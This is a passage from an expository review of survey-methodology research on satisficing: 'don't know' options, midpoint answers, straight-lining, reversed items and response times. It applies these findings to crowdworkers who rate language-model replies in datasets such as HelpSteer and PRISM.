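The reason is harder to determine. Elkjær and Wlezien assume that satisficers who answer "don't know" have the same mix of opinions as everyone else, so that only guessing can move the balance. But if satisficers in the least informed group mostly opposed a policy, their choosing "don't know" would raise support in the same way. When the balance moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted, the researchers suggested that people without opinions had relied on rules of thumb instead of guessing at random. This explanation is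 plausible and fits the experiments on obscure laws, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

Their assumption does allow an estimate of how many people guess. Let $d$ be the share who would answer "don't know" if they could, $s_1$ the support among people who give an opinion when the option is there, and $s_0$ the support when it isn't. If a share $g$ of the would-be "don't know" answers turn into coin tosses and the others turn into real opinions, then

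$$s_0 = (1-dg)\,s_1 + dg \times 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{d\,(s_1-0.5)}$$

With a shift of 1 point, 15 percent answering "don't know" and average support of about 68 percent, $g$ is 0.01 / (0.15 × 0.18), or 0.37. Elkjær and Wlezien report the same figure, with 37 percent of the people who would have said "don't know" guessing at random and the rest having an opinion. They put the share who guessed at 73 percent among the least informed and 4 percent among the best informed.

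The 37 percent estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the 1-point shift, which has a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 2.3 points. That range would put the share of guessers anywhere from none to about four-fifths.

Taken at face value, though, the estimate fits the earlier results of Krosnick and colleagues. If 37 percent of 15 percent are guessing, only 5.6 percent of all answers are random guesses. If answers correlate at 0.70 between two interviews when the form has a don't-know option, the guesses made without that option would lower the correlation only to 0.66. An experiment would need about 3,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Krosnick and colleagues could therefore have found no loss of quality even though some people were guessing.

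Elkjær and Wlezien recommend leaving out a "don't know" option on prominent issues, where most people have opinions, and considering it on obscure ones. Their evidence supports this advice better than it supports a single rule for all issues. One participant, who had answered "don't know" on the estate tax and was then asked the same question without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was forced and that they should treat it as invalid.

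### Skipping, "don't know" and filter questions

How openly a form invites people to decline affects how many do so. van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions?*, compared four ways of asking the same 14 questions. In 2012, 5,728 members of a Dutch internet panel, recruited from a random sample, each got one of these versions:

| Version | Average share giving no answer | Average time for all questions |
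|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" mentioned in the question and listed as an option | 16% | 196 seconds |
| "Don't know" listed as an option | 14% | 186 seconds |
| No such option, but people could skip | 1% | 183 seconds |
| An answer required | 0% | 181 seconds |

As on Prolific, people hardly ever skipped, even though the instructions allowed it. Letting raters leave a box blank therefore probably can't replace a visible "don't know" option.

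Van de Maat argues that the completion times are evidence against satisficing, since people looking for a shortcut should finish sooner when they have one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the first version took significantly longer than the others, and it had more text to read. An average over all respondents could also hide a few people who used "don't know" to answer quickly. Comparing how long people took to answer "don't know" with how long they took to give other answers would be more informative.

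With "don't know" answers excluded, opinion looked nearly the same in all four versions, which matches the small average shift on Prolific. But van de Maat analyzed all respondents together, which could hide effects among people who knew little about politics. And on evenly divided questions, random guesses wouldn't change the balance of opinion.

Counting "don't know" as a result can change the findings a lot. When people were asked whether they agreed that the United Nations has too little power, more than a third of those offered a "don't know" option chose it, more than chose either "agree" or "disagree" alone. Without the option, 51 percent agreed. A newspaper could honestly report widespread uncertainty from the version with the option and a narrow majority from the version without it.

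A filter question encourages people more strongly to say they have no opinion. It first asks whether they have one, and only those who say yes get the question itself. In the experiments on obscure laws, filters removed most of the invented opinions. In principle, though, a filter also makes satisficing easier, because people can skip the whole question by answering "no".

Filters had mixed effects in two later experiments by van de Maat, which used panels of volunteers. In one panel, an average of 18 percent said they had no opinion when given a filter, while 9 percent chose an ordinary don't-know option. In the other, the figures were 5 percent with the filter and 10 percent with the ordinary option. The panels differed in who belonged to them, whether members were paid, and whether members were used to a don't-know option, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The balance of opinion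 again hardly changed with the format.

### Who leaves?

Whether a don't-know option helps depends on who chooses it. Suppose that 48 of 100 people favour a policy, 32 oppose it and 20 have no opinion, so true support among those with an opinion is 60 percent. If everyone must answer and the 20 split evenly, 58 people will answer in favour, and the estimate will be 2 points too low.

If the question offers a don't-know option, all 20 people without an opinion take it, but so do 16 people who have one and would rather not work it out. If 12 of these 16 are supporters and 4 are opponents, 36 supporters and 28 opponents remain, and the estimate is 56.25 percent. This is less accurate than the estimate from forcing everyone to answer, even though the option removed every non-attitude. If the 16 had matched the split among everyone with an opinion, averaging 9.6 supporters and 6.4 opponents, the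 estimate would have been 60 percent.

The option also leaves fewer answers to analyse, so chance affects the result more. The table combines both kinds of error. "Typical error" is the root mean square distance from the true 60 percent, for surveys that ask 100 or 1,000 people.

| | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 people | Typical error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must answer | 58% | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
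| "Don't know" offered, the 16 leave in proportion | 60% | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| "Don't know" offered, 12 supporters and 4 opponents leave | 56.25% | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |

In the small survey, forcing everyone to answer works best, because losing 36 of 100 answers harms the estimate more than 20 guesses do. In the large survey, the don't-know option gives a better estimate if people opt out in proportion and a much worse one if they don't. More answers reduce chance error but can't remove the bias.

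Selection bias of this kind does occur. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Adam Berinsky, who found that some people use "don't know" to avoid giving a socially unacceptable answer on subjects such as racial integration. The remaining respondents look more supportive of integration than the public is. People who answer "don't know" for this reason aren't satisficing, since they know what they think and choose not to report it.

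On less sensitive subjects, the people who have opinions but choose "don't know" may come from each side roughly in proportion to its size. That would explain why the balance of opinion was so stable in van de Maat's experiments. But a researcher can't check this from the answers alone, because they don't include those people's opinions. The usual check is to give a random group the question without the option, as these experiments did, but that group's answers mix the missing opinions with guesses.

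Factual questions are easier to study because researchers know the right answer. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Robert Luskin and John Bullock, who found that "don't know" on such questions mostly means a lack of knowledge. This finding should be more relevant than the estate tax evidence to a rater judging correctness.

### Combining "don't know" with a middle category

Most of the questions so far had two sides and no middle. When a scale has a middle category but no "don't know" option, people without an opinion can choose the middle instead of picking a side at random, and many do. Adding a "don't know" option should lead these hidden "don't knows" to choose it instead.

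Several online experiments have found this. In the table, each share is the percentage of people who chose the middle answer.

| Experiment | Subject | Without "don't know" | With "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, Australia | Quality of Chinese universities | 47% | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, Australia | Quality of Chinese entertainment | 40% | 27% |
| van de Maat, Netherlands | Income differences | 28–30% | 20–21% |
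| Lindgren and colleagues, Sweden | Increasing the number of wolves | 41% | 28% |
| Lindgren and colleagues, Sweden | Raising unemployment benefits | 22% | 19% |

The two Australian questions are the closest to a rater's task. People rated each thing on a five-point scale from worst to best among wealthy nations, with "average" in the middle. When "not sure" was available, almost a third of the "average" ratings for Chinese universities disappeared, and few of the other ratings changed notably. Many Australians had apparently been calling the universities average because they knew nothing about them.

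Pew also asked Americans how much confidence they had in world leaders, on a four-point scale with no middle category. Offering the option "never heard of this person" for Indian prime minister Narendra Modi reduced "some confidence" from 34 to 20 percent and "not too much confidence" from 42 to 25 percent. The shares with a lot of confidence or none hardly changed. When a scale has no middle, people without an opinion seem to choose the mild answers on either side of where it would be. If a developer removed the 3 from a five-point rating form, raters who don't know might choose 2 or 4 instead.

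Wetzelhütter's experiment with Austrian students helps show which way people move between a middle category and a "don't know" option, because it tested every combination of the two. Students who had a middle category but no "don't know" option chose the middle for about 7 of 20 questions on average, while those with both options chose it for about 4. Adding a middle category to a form that already had "don't know" lowered the share of "don't know" answers by only one to three percentage points.

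Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar suggested in 1997 that some people answer "don't know" because they are neutral or ambivalent and the form offers no suitable answer. If this were common, adding a middle category would have drawn many people away from "don't know". These students seldom used "don't know" to express a middle opinion, but they often chose a middle answer when they would otherwise have said "don't know".

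The effect of a don't-know option also depended on experience with the subject. Wetzelhütter compared students who had voted in student elections with those who hadn't. The option significantly reduced middle answers on all three sets of questions among non-voters, but on only one among voters. This supports the common advice to offer the option when people are unfamiliar with the subject and omit it when they know the subject well. But voting is a rough measure of experience, and only 7.3 percent of the invited students completed the survey.

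One comparison appears to contradict these results. Researchers surveyed about 200 Americans each year in 2019, 2020 and 2021, asking 14 questions on politics and the economy with a seven-point scale from extreme disagreement to extreme agreement. Only the 2020 and 2021 surveys had a "don't know" checkbox. The share of neutral answers didn't differ significantly between 2019 and either later year on any question, and the researchers concluded that the checkbox was unnecessary.

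The researchers didn't assign people to the versions at random, so changes in opinion between 2019 and 2021 could have hidden an effect. The 2021 sample also came from a different panel, and the surveys were small. If a quarter of people chose the midpoint in 2019, a comparison with 200 people in each year would reliably detect only a fall of about 11 percentage points or more.

The researchers are also inconsistent about what stayed the same. They first report no change in neutral answers, but later say that neutral and "don't know" answers together equalled the neutral answers of 2019. If the combined share stayed the same, neutral answers must have fallen by as much as the checkbox attracted, which would mean that many earlier midpoint answers had really been "don't knows". The researchers conclude that the checkbox can be omitted because the midpoint already serves as a "don't know",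 but this is a poor reason for anyone who wants to treat midpoint answers as opinions.

The British interviews in *Middle alternatives revisited* are a better counterexample, because the researchers did randomize. Adding "don't know" to the card barely reduced hidden don't knows. The difference from the online results may come from having an interviewer. In the earlier round of interviews, many people volunteered "don't know" when it wasn't on the card, so most people willing to say it had probably said it already. People can't volunteer it on a web form, so a visible option makes more difference there.

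In the Swedish data on the question about wolves, people who chose the middle only for reasons unrelated to a middle opinion made up 25 percent of all respondents without a don't-know option and 15 percent with one. People whose reasons did fit a middle opinion fell only from about 11 to 10 percent. The don't-know option therefore drew most of its answers from people who didn't belong in the middle, but it reached only about two-fifths of them. The others still chose the middle even though "don't know" was on the same screen.

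## Straight-lining: the same answer down the list

People who have no opinion but answer anyway may also give several questions the same answer. Krosnick and Alwin describe an example from Schuman and Presser, who asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. The answers were strongly correlated when people weren't offered a way to decline. When people could first say they had no opinion, and those who did were left out, the correlation dropped to zero. Much of the link may therefore have come from people with no view on either question, although some people with views may also have said they had none to save effort.

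A rating form offers more opportunities for this. The rater with the rice answer has five scores to enter, one below the other, and could enter 4 for all of them. *Straightlining* (Kim, Dykema and colleagues, 2019) defines straight-lining as giving identical or nearly identical answers to a battery, a set of items that share one response scale. Researchers also use the broader term "nondifferentiation" for ratings that vary little from item to item. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* (Skogen, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) separates perfect straight-lining, where every answer is the same, from partial straight-lining, where an unusually long run of answers is the same.

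### Halo effects and scoring habits

Scores can also look alike because of a halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the rating of every attribute. A rater who is impressed by the warning about the bacterium might honestly come to see the whole reply as more accurate and better organised than it is. Other raters habitually use only one part of the scale, for instance because they dislike giving low marks. The three are easier to tell apart when a rater has scored several replies:

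| | Excellent reply | Middling reply | Terrible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-lining | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Strong halo effect | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Habit of scoring high | 5, 5, 5, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 |

A rater who glances at each reply, forms a quick impression and enters it five times is satisficing, but her scores look the same as those from the halo effect in the table. A rater with a halo effect may have read every word, and nobody can tell the two apart from the scores alone.

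Scoring habits are easier to correct. Krosnick and Alwin's statistical model of ratings of child qualities allowed for people anchoring their answers at different heights on the scale. Among people who varied their ratings, those with more education tended to anchor lower. One common correction is to standardize the scores, which Brown and Daniel, in *Scaling of Ratings*, include in their review of methods for scaling ratings:

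$$z = \frac{x - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

If a rater's scores average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, standardising them turns her 3 into −2, a very low score, while a 3 from someone who averages 3 becomes 0. This is only fair if the raters saw replies of similar quality, since otherwise it penalises replies whose rater happened to see mostly good ones. It also doesn't work for someone who always enters 4, because the calculation divides by her standard deviation, which is zero.

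### How to measure it

The simplest measure is whether all the answers are identical. Another is the longest run, the largest number of identical answers in a row. The within-person standard deviation measures how far a person's $J$ answers spread around their own average $\bar{x}$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

The differentiation index uses $p_k$, the share of answers at scale point $k$:

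$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the probability that two answers picked at random, with the same one allowed to come up twice, are at different points on the scale. Here are all four measures for three raters who scored five attributes:

| Scores | All identical? | Longest run | Standard deviation | Differentiation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 4, 2, 4 | no | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
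| 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | no | 4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

For the rater in the second row, three-fifths of the scores are 4s, one-fifth are 3s and one-fifth are 2s, so the index is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56.

Of these measures, only the longest run depends on the order of the attributes. If the attribute that got a 4 in the last row had come third on the form, the scores would be 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 and the longest run would fall from 4 to 2.

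The standard deviation and the index can also give conflicting results. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 have a standard deviation of 1.96, far higher than any in the table, but an index of only 0.48. Krosnick and Alwin note that the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is highest when someone puts half the items at the top and half at the bottom. Most people would not call that fine discrimination. The index has the opposite weakness, because it ignores distance and treats a 4 and a 5 as no more alike than a 1 and a 5.

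The choice of measure affected one of their results. Parents and people without children did not differ in the variance of their ratings of the child qualities, but parents differentiated significantly less on the index (0.43 compared with 0.48), the reverse of what satisficing theory predicts.

A long questionnaire also needs a cut-off for how long a run is suspicious. Skogen and colleagues surveyed 3,285 Norwegian teenagers, who answered 64 consecutive questions about social media on five-point scales. For the middle half of the teenagers, the longest run of identical answers was between 5 and 9. The researchers used a standard rule for outliers, which sets the cut-off at one and a half times the width of that range above its top, or 9 + 1.5 × (9 − 5) = 15. They flagged the 5.4 percent of teenagers whose longest run exceeded 15. This cut-off is relative, though. If straight-lining had been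 much more common, typical runs would have been longer and the cut-off higher.

### Early evidence from rating batteries

Krosnick and Alwin's study of child qualities remains a useful example because nearly every quality on the list was desirable. They expected a satisficer to rate everything as highly important, while someone making an effort would try to separate the merely good from the essential. About 42 percent of people gave at least 9 of the 13 qualities the same rating. Differentiation rose steadily with education:

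| Education | Average variance of a person's ratings | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.32 | 4.21 |
| High school graduate | 0.39 | 4.14 |
| Some college | 0.50 | 4.01 |
| College graduate | 0.63 | 4.00 |

This fits the theory, but people with less schooling may also have sincerely believed that more of the qualities were extremely important. Krosnick and Alwin concede that real differences in preferences could explain some of the variation and that they could only speculate about how much.

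Kim and colleagues later tested whether the link with education depends on how researchers measure straight-lining. In two surveys, they compared five measures, including whether all answers were identical, the largest number of identical ratings, the standard deviation and a measure of variation across scale points. Less educated people straight-lined more on every measure in both surveys, except on the standard deviation in one of them, a 2010 survey about alcohol among young adults in Wisconsin. The exception may arise because people who mostly repeat one answer but occasionally jump to the far end of the scale can have a high standard deviation.

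They also compared mail and web surveys. The 2010 survey randomly assigned people to get a paper or web questionnaire first, and a 2013 survey randomly assigned households to mail, web or a combination. After adjusting for gender, ethnicity and education, they found no significant difference in straight-lining on any measure. Moving a rating form from paper to a screen therefore probably has little effect on straight-lining by itself. But people fill in both kinds of form alone, so the result doesn't show whether an interviewer would change how much they straight-line.

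### When identical answers are sincere

A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about being bullied. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, call this valid straight-lining. They define it as identical answers to a series of questions from a respondent who is motivated to read them carefully and answer truthfully. They argue that treating straight-lining as a sign of bad data is a logical mistake, because satisficing isn't its only cause.

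They go further and argue that better questions can produce more straight-lining. In their model, a person has a true position $\eta$ on whatever a battery measures, such as satisfaction with life. For question $j$ she forms a mental answer

$$X^*_j = \lambda_j\,\eta + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the question's validity, meaning how strongly her true position affects her answer, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. She then picks the option that covers her mental answer. Nobody in the model is lazy, so every case of straight-lining is valid.

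Reuning and Plutzer based their first simulation on five statements about satisfaction with life from the American Health and Retirement Survey. Each had six options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and "strongly agree" covered all mental answers above 1. Suppose a very satisfied person has a true position of 2. With a validity of 0.8 and an error of 0.7, her mental answers centre on 1.6, so she will strongly agree with any one statement 80.4 percent of the time and with all five 34 percent of the time (0.804⁵). The table gives the probability of strongly agreeing with all five for four combinations of validity and error, along with the share of all simulated people who straight-lined on any option, averaged over 500 samples of 1,000 people.

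| Validity | Error | Very satisfied person strongly agrees with all five | Simulated people who straight-lined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 34% | 7.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 54% | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 51% | 11.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 75% | 16.3% |

With less error, people depart from their usual answer by accident less often, and higher validity moves people with strong feelings further into the end categories. In the real survey, 16.4 percent of respondents straight-lined, nearly the same share as in the last row. Based on this match, Reuning and Plutzer warn that a researcher who removed the straight-liners might be removing mainly careful people.

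That warning is too strong for this survey. From the real answers, they estimated a validity of 0.74 and an error of 0.67, which are much closer to the first row than to the last. On those figures, careful people would account for less than half of the real straight-lining. The simulation shows that sincere straight-lining can be common, but it can't show how many people in the survey were sincere.

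Better data can also mean less straight-lining. Reuning and Plutzer also simulated questions about how often people experience everyday discrimination, which many can truthfully answer with "never" every time. Between 43 and 63 percent of careful respondents straight-lined, depending on the size of the error and the wording of the options. In this simulation, 15 percent of people failed to recognise discrimination and always answered "never", and another 15 percent reported too much of it. Removing both kinds of bias from one version lowered straight-lining from 63 to 51 percent.

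Removing valid straight-liners can also distort a study's conclusions. Reuning and Plutzer used the simulated life satisfaction scores to estimate how much past discrimination lowers satisfaction. Dropping everyone who straight-lined made the estimated effect 13 percent smaller with the questions in the first row of the table, and 24 percent smaller with those in the last. The people dropped were mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, so the analysis lost many of its most informative cases. Reuning and Plutzer advise against deleting straight-liners routinely. They suggest treating the suspect answers as missing and estimating them statistically, which keeps the person's other answers.

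In real surveys, the rate of straight-lining depends heavily on the questions. Schonlau and Toepoel (2015), in *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, studied ten batteries that a Dutch web panel answered in repeated annual surveys. In the first year, between 14.5 and 46.2 percent of people straight-lined on batteries where identical answers could plainly be sincere, such as a non-religious person answering "no" to questions about believing in Adam and Eve, the Bible and the Koran. Fewer than 2 percent did so on batteries where identical answers made little sense, such as rating confidence in 16 institutions, from the Dutch parliament to the United Nations, on an 11-point scale. Part of this gap is mechanical, because a person answering carelessly is more likely to repeat one answer throughout a short list of yes-or-no questions than throughout 16 eleven-point ones.

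Straight-lining also became more common as people gained experience on the panel. On the institutions battery, it rose from 1.0 percent in the first year to 3.1 percent in the seventh. Panel members also used the same short battery to evaluate most of the surveys they completed, and straight-lining on it rose for about four years, to roughly 8 percent. Raters who fill in the same form hundreds of times might also straight-line more over time, although they are doing a job and panel members are volunteers who receive a small payment.

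How often a rater can sincerely give five identical scores depends on the attributes. If all five ran from bad to good, a flawless reply would deserve five top marks. On HelpSteer's form, five top marks would also mean that the reply was verbose and written at expert level, and a good answer about leftover rice is unlikely to be both.

### Reversed items

A reversed item is worded so that someone with a consistent view should answer it at the opposite end of the scale. In Reuning and Plutzer's first simulation, reversing one of the five life satisfaction statements cut straight-lining among careful people from 7.3 to 0.14 percent. Anyone who still straight-lines is therefore much more likely to be satisficing. Suppose that 5 percent of respondents are satisficers who give every item the same answer, and the rest are careful. Satisficers will then make up 42 percent of straight-liners without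 a reversed item and 97 percent with one.

The method doesn't work in the middle of the scale, because someone who is neutral about a statement is also neutral about its opposite. Reuning and Plutzer simulated a five-option scale with a neutral midpoint and a population centred on it. With accurate questions, 14.2 percent of careful people straight-lined, including 4.0 percent who chose the midpoint throughout. Reversing one statement removed almost all the straight-lining at other points, but the share who chose the midpoint throughout stayed at 4.0 percent.

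*Strategies and Lessons Learned During Cleaning of Data From Research Panel Participants* therefore looked only for identical answers at the extremes, such as strongly agreeing both that vaccines are generally safe and that they are dangerous. This avoids flagging sincerely neutral people but misses satisficers who choose the midpoint throughout, and there may be many of them. In *From Willingness to Practice* (2026), a survey about the teaching of critical thinking, 29 of the 341 respondents gave the same answer to all 42 items, and 27 of those 29 chose the midpoint.

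A longer battery makes it easier to tell straight-lining from considered neutral answers. In Reuning and Plutzer's model, a perfectly neutral person with an error of 0.5 picks the midpoint 68 percent of the time on any one item, 15 percent of the time on five items in a row, and only about once in nine million on 42 in a row. The 27 people were therefore probably not giving considered neutral answers to each item. Some may still have been honest, because a person with no opinion on anything in the survey could choose the midpoint 42 times without any random error. The survey team excluded all 27 as extreme straight-liners.

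Reversed items also have practical problems. Some questions have no natural opposite, and Reuning and Plutzer give the example of asking people how often they did not protest. A developer could ask "how misleading is this reply?" alongside a question about correctness, but a careful rater who is used to high numbers being good might misread it and give scores that look contradictory.

### Response times

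Speed provides evidence that doesn't depend on what people answered. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, studied 5,523 members of a Dutch web panel who answered 54 questions about politics and values. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, or 12 seconds for a 40-word question. People in the fastest quarter in both halves of the survey straight-lined on an average of 1.9 of 8 batteries, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. The table shows four of the batteries.

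| Battery | Straight-lined, speeding | Straight-lined, not speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration: eight statements, some opposed | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Marriage: seven statements, some opposed | 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Duties to parents: four statements, same direction | 41.8% | 13.8% |
| Whether mothers should work: four situations, three options | 49.6% | 26.9% |

Fast, identical answers to opposed statements are the clearest evidence of carelessness. Hardly anyone who took their time gave the same answer to every statement about immigration, while almost a third of those who sped did. On the question about mothers, more than a quarter of the slower people gave identical answers, and many of them probably meant it, so a fast straight-liner there could be careless or hold a firm view.

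Zhang and Conrad stress that quick answers are often good ones, since people with stable, well-formed opinions tend to answer faster. Their threshold can also count people as speeding when they had time to read and think. At the typical reading speed they cite for college students, about 200 milliseconds per word, a student would finish the 40-word question in 8 seconds. She could then think for more than 3 seconds and still count as speeding. On average, people sped on 15 of the 54 questions, so a single fast answer is weak evidence of carelessness.

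Total completion time is a weaker signal. The Norwegian teenagers whom Skogen and colleagues flagged took a median of 29 minutes to finish the survey, compared with 33 for the others. But the groups overlapped heavily, and a quarter of the flagged teenagers took 38 minutes or more. Someone may answer most of a survey carefully and rush one section, or straight-line slowly while chatting to a friend.

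Rating times are also hard to interpret, because raters should spend most of their time reading. At 300 milliseconds per word, a 200-word reply takes a minute to read, so a rater who submits five scores after 15 seconds can't have read it all. But a rater who reads for two minutes and then enters five 4s in three seconds may have thought about each attribute while reading, or may have lost interest at the end.

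Checking the reliability of the answers can't expose straight-lining, and may even hide it. Among the Norwegian teenagers, Cronbach's alpha for the questions about being excluded or treated badly online was 0.99 for the straight-liners and 0.79 for everyone else. People who repeat one answer are perfectly consistent, so a developer who checks only internal consistency would rank the least informative raters highest.

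Software can also react to suspicious answers as people give them. Zhang and Conrad describe a 2013 experiment by Zhang in which people got a prompt when they sped or straight-lined on a series of batteries. The prompts reduced both behaviours. But a prompt about identical answers may teach people to vary them arbitrarily, which would make satisficing harder to detect without making anyone more careful. A prompt about speed carries less of this risk.

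### Showing one item at a time

Batteries often appear as a grid, with the items in rows and the response options in columns, so a person can click straight down one column. Reuning and Plutzer, citing Kim and colleagues, report that straight-lining is more common in grids but still occurs when people see the items one at a time. Separate screens only make it less convenient to repeat an answer.

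Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, tested a more elaborate version, a web survey that looks like a chat and shows questions one at a time. Users preferred it to a traditional questionnaire, and the researchers report equal reliability and higher response quality. But the chat also used a colloquial style and could include stories and images, so its advantage may have had little to do with separating the questions.

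Separate screens also make it harder for a rater to check her answers against each other. On a grid, she can see that she has given a reply full marks for correctness and a low mark for helpfulness, and check whether she means both. Separate screens do little to reduce a halo effect, because the rater still remembers what she thought of the reply.

A developer who suspects a halo effect could have different people score different attributes. In HelpSteer2, the same raters scored both helpfulness and correctness, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. If separate groups scored the two attributes, scoring one could not directly influence a rater's score for the other. The correlation would fall somewhat anyway, because raters disagree even about a single attribute. A fall much larger than that disagreement could explain would point to a halo effect, while a smaller one would support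 Wang and colleagues' view that accuracy largely determines how helpful a reply is. Even with separate groups, a rater scoring only correctness could be swayed by how well the reply was written.

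## Whether the survey findings hold for ratings of model responses

Nearly all the evidence on satisficing comes from people answering questionnaires, which is different work from scoring a chatbot's replies. Satisficing theory assumes that careful answering takes effort, that the effort people make depends on difficulty, ability and motivation, and that low effort leaves recognisable patterns in the answers. These assumptions don't all apply equally well to raters.

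### Comparing the two tasks

The first premise holds at least as well for raters. Most survey questions take a few seconds to read, but a rater has to read a whole reply and perhaps check its facts. The roughly 200 raters for HelpSteer scored an average of about 186 responses each. At a minute per response, reading alone would take each rater more than three hours, so skimming can save a lot of time.

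The second premise is harder to apply, because most differences between the two tasks could push effort either way:

| Difference from a survey | Why it could reduce satisficing | Why it could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating is paid work | A careless rater may lose the work | A fixed payment per task rewards speed |
| The task repeats many times | Practice makes the form easier to use | Raters get bored and tired |
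| The reply is on the screen | There is less to recall from memory | There is more to read |
| Someone may check the scores | Carelessness has a cost | Entering the usual score may pass the check |
| Some questions have a correct answer | A rater can look it up | Looking it up takes time |

Raters who are paid a fixed amount can have a strong incentive to hurry. For *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to judge text summaries and edited photos. They paid £3 to £9 on completion, depending on how long each version typically took, or about £9 an hour. Anyone who finished in half the typical time would have earned about £18 an hour.

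The researchers kept 360 of the 635 people who took part. They excluded people for answering too fast, taking part twice, giving inconsistent personal details or having a poor record on the recruitment platform, but they don't say how many they excluded for each reason. The speed test was lenient, since it required only a little over three seconds per round for the summaries, which is enough time to read about ten words at 300 milliseconds per word.

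The survey evidence suggests that effort declines somewhat with repetition. Members of the Dutch web panel straight-lined more as they gained experience, and order effects in the Gallup interviews were larger for later questions. These findings may not apply to raters, who are doing a job and see a new reply each time. A developer could test for fatigue by giving each rater the same kinds of replies in random order, then comparing the reliability of early and late scores.

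Having the reply on the screen helps a rater judge its coherence more than its correctness. But a rater who doesn't know how long rice keeps can look it up if the pay and the time limit allow, which isn't an option for a survey respondent asked for her opinion of the European Commission.

Whether checking works depends on how the developer does it. Suppose again that 10 percent of replies deserve a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 50 percent a 5. A rater who enters 4 every time is never more than one point off, so she might look careful if the developer checks her agreement with other raters. A test reply that plainly deserves a 1 would expose her. Test replies with known ratings should therefore discourage strong satisficing, but they won't catch a rater who reads just enough to spot the terrible replies.

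The third premise needs the most adjustment. On opinion scales, researchers look for low effort in midpoint and "don't know" answers. On a quality scale where most replies are good, a 4 may be the easiest score to defend. A hurried rater may also score a reply on something visible without reading it, such as its length.

### What the ratings in PRISM show

The best public data for studying this behaviour come from the PRISM dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 crowdworkers held conversations with language models. In each conversation, a participant wrote an opening prompt and rated replies from up to four models. They then continued with the model they had rated highest, and rated two more of its replies at each turn. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and couldn't see the underlying score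 from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of the ratings from opening turns, given by 1,396 participants. Within a typical conversation, the highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart, so most participants weren't giving every reply the same score. But placing four sliders at random would typically produce a wider gap, of about 61 points, so the spread doesn't show that participants rated carefully.

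The ratings were partly predictable, which is better evidence that participants took care. The model that wrote a reply, the reply's position on the screen and twelve features of its text together explained about 26 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. These factors would have explained almost none of it if participants had placed the sliders at random. The remaining 74 percent includes the effects of carelessness and of everything these factors don't capture, such as whether the reply was correct.

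Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and the model. Longer replies may be more useful, or participants may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality.

There is some evidence for each explanation. After a conversation, participants rated how factual and informative their favourite opening reply was. They rated it higher when it was longer than the other replies (a standardised association of 0.09), while its density of numbers and names made almost no difference (0.01). We'd expect this from people who can't check the facts and take length as a sign of knowledge. Density is a crude measure, though, since a reply can be full of wrong numbers. But participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations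 gave length less weight in their ratings, so some of the effect reflects what people want.

The correlation between length and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was only 0.08, but this doesn't contradict the PRISM result. The HelpSteer2 correlation covers replies to different prompts, and a short reply is often all the user needs. Chen and colleagues instead compared replies to the same prompt.

PRISM also offers some evidence on identical attribute scores. Before their conversations, participants rated how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, on sliders from 0 to 100. Only 33 of the 1,396 (2.4 percent) gave all seven the same rating, and some of them may sincerely have thought that everything mattered equally. But this was an ordinary survey question asked once at the start, so it doesn't show how people rate their hundredth reply. Counting identical scores in HelpSteer would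 be a better test, because hardly any reply deserves the same score for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

When participants rated their favourite reply on the same seven qualities, they could also choose "N/A". In conversations on topics they picked themselves, they chose it 21 percent of the time when asked whether the reply reflected their values, and 19 percent of the time when asked whether it covered several viewpoints. So raters will decline to give a rating, if they have that option, when the question doesn't fit the reply. But "N/A" is easier to choose than "don't know", because it implies a fault in the question rather than in the rater.

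### Do raters contradict themselves?

A rater with a considered opinion of a reply should score it about the same when she sees it again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) used this idea in *Position* to argue that many ratings used to train language models aren't genuine preferences.

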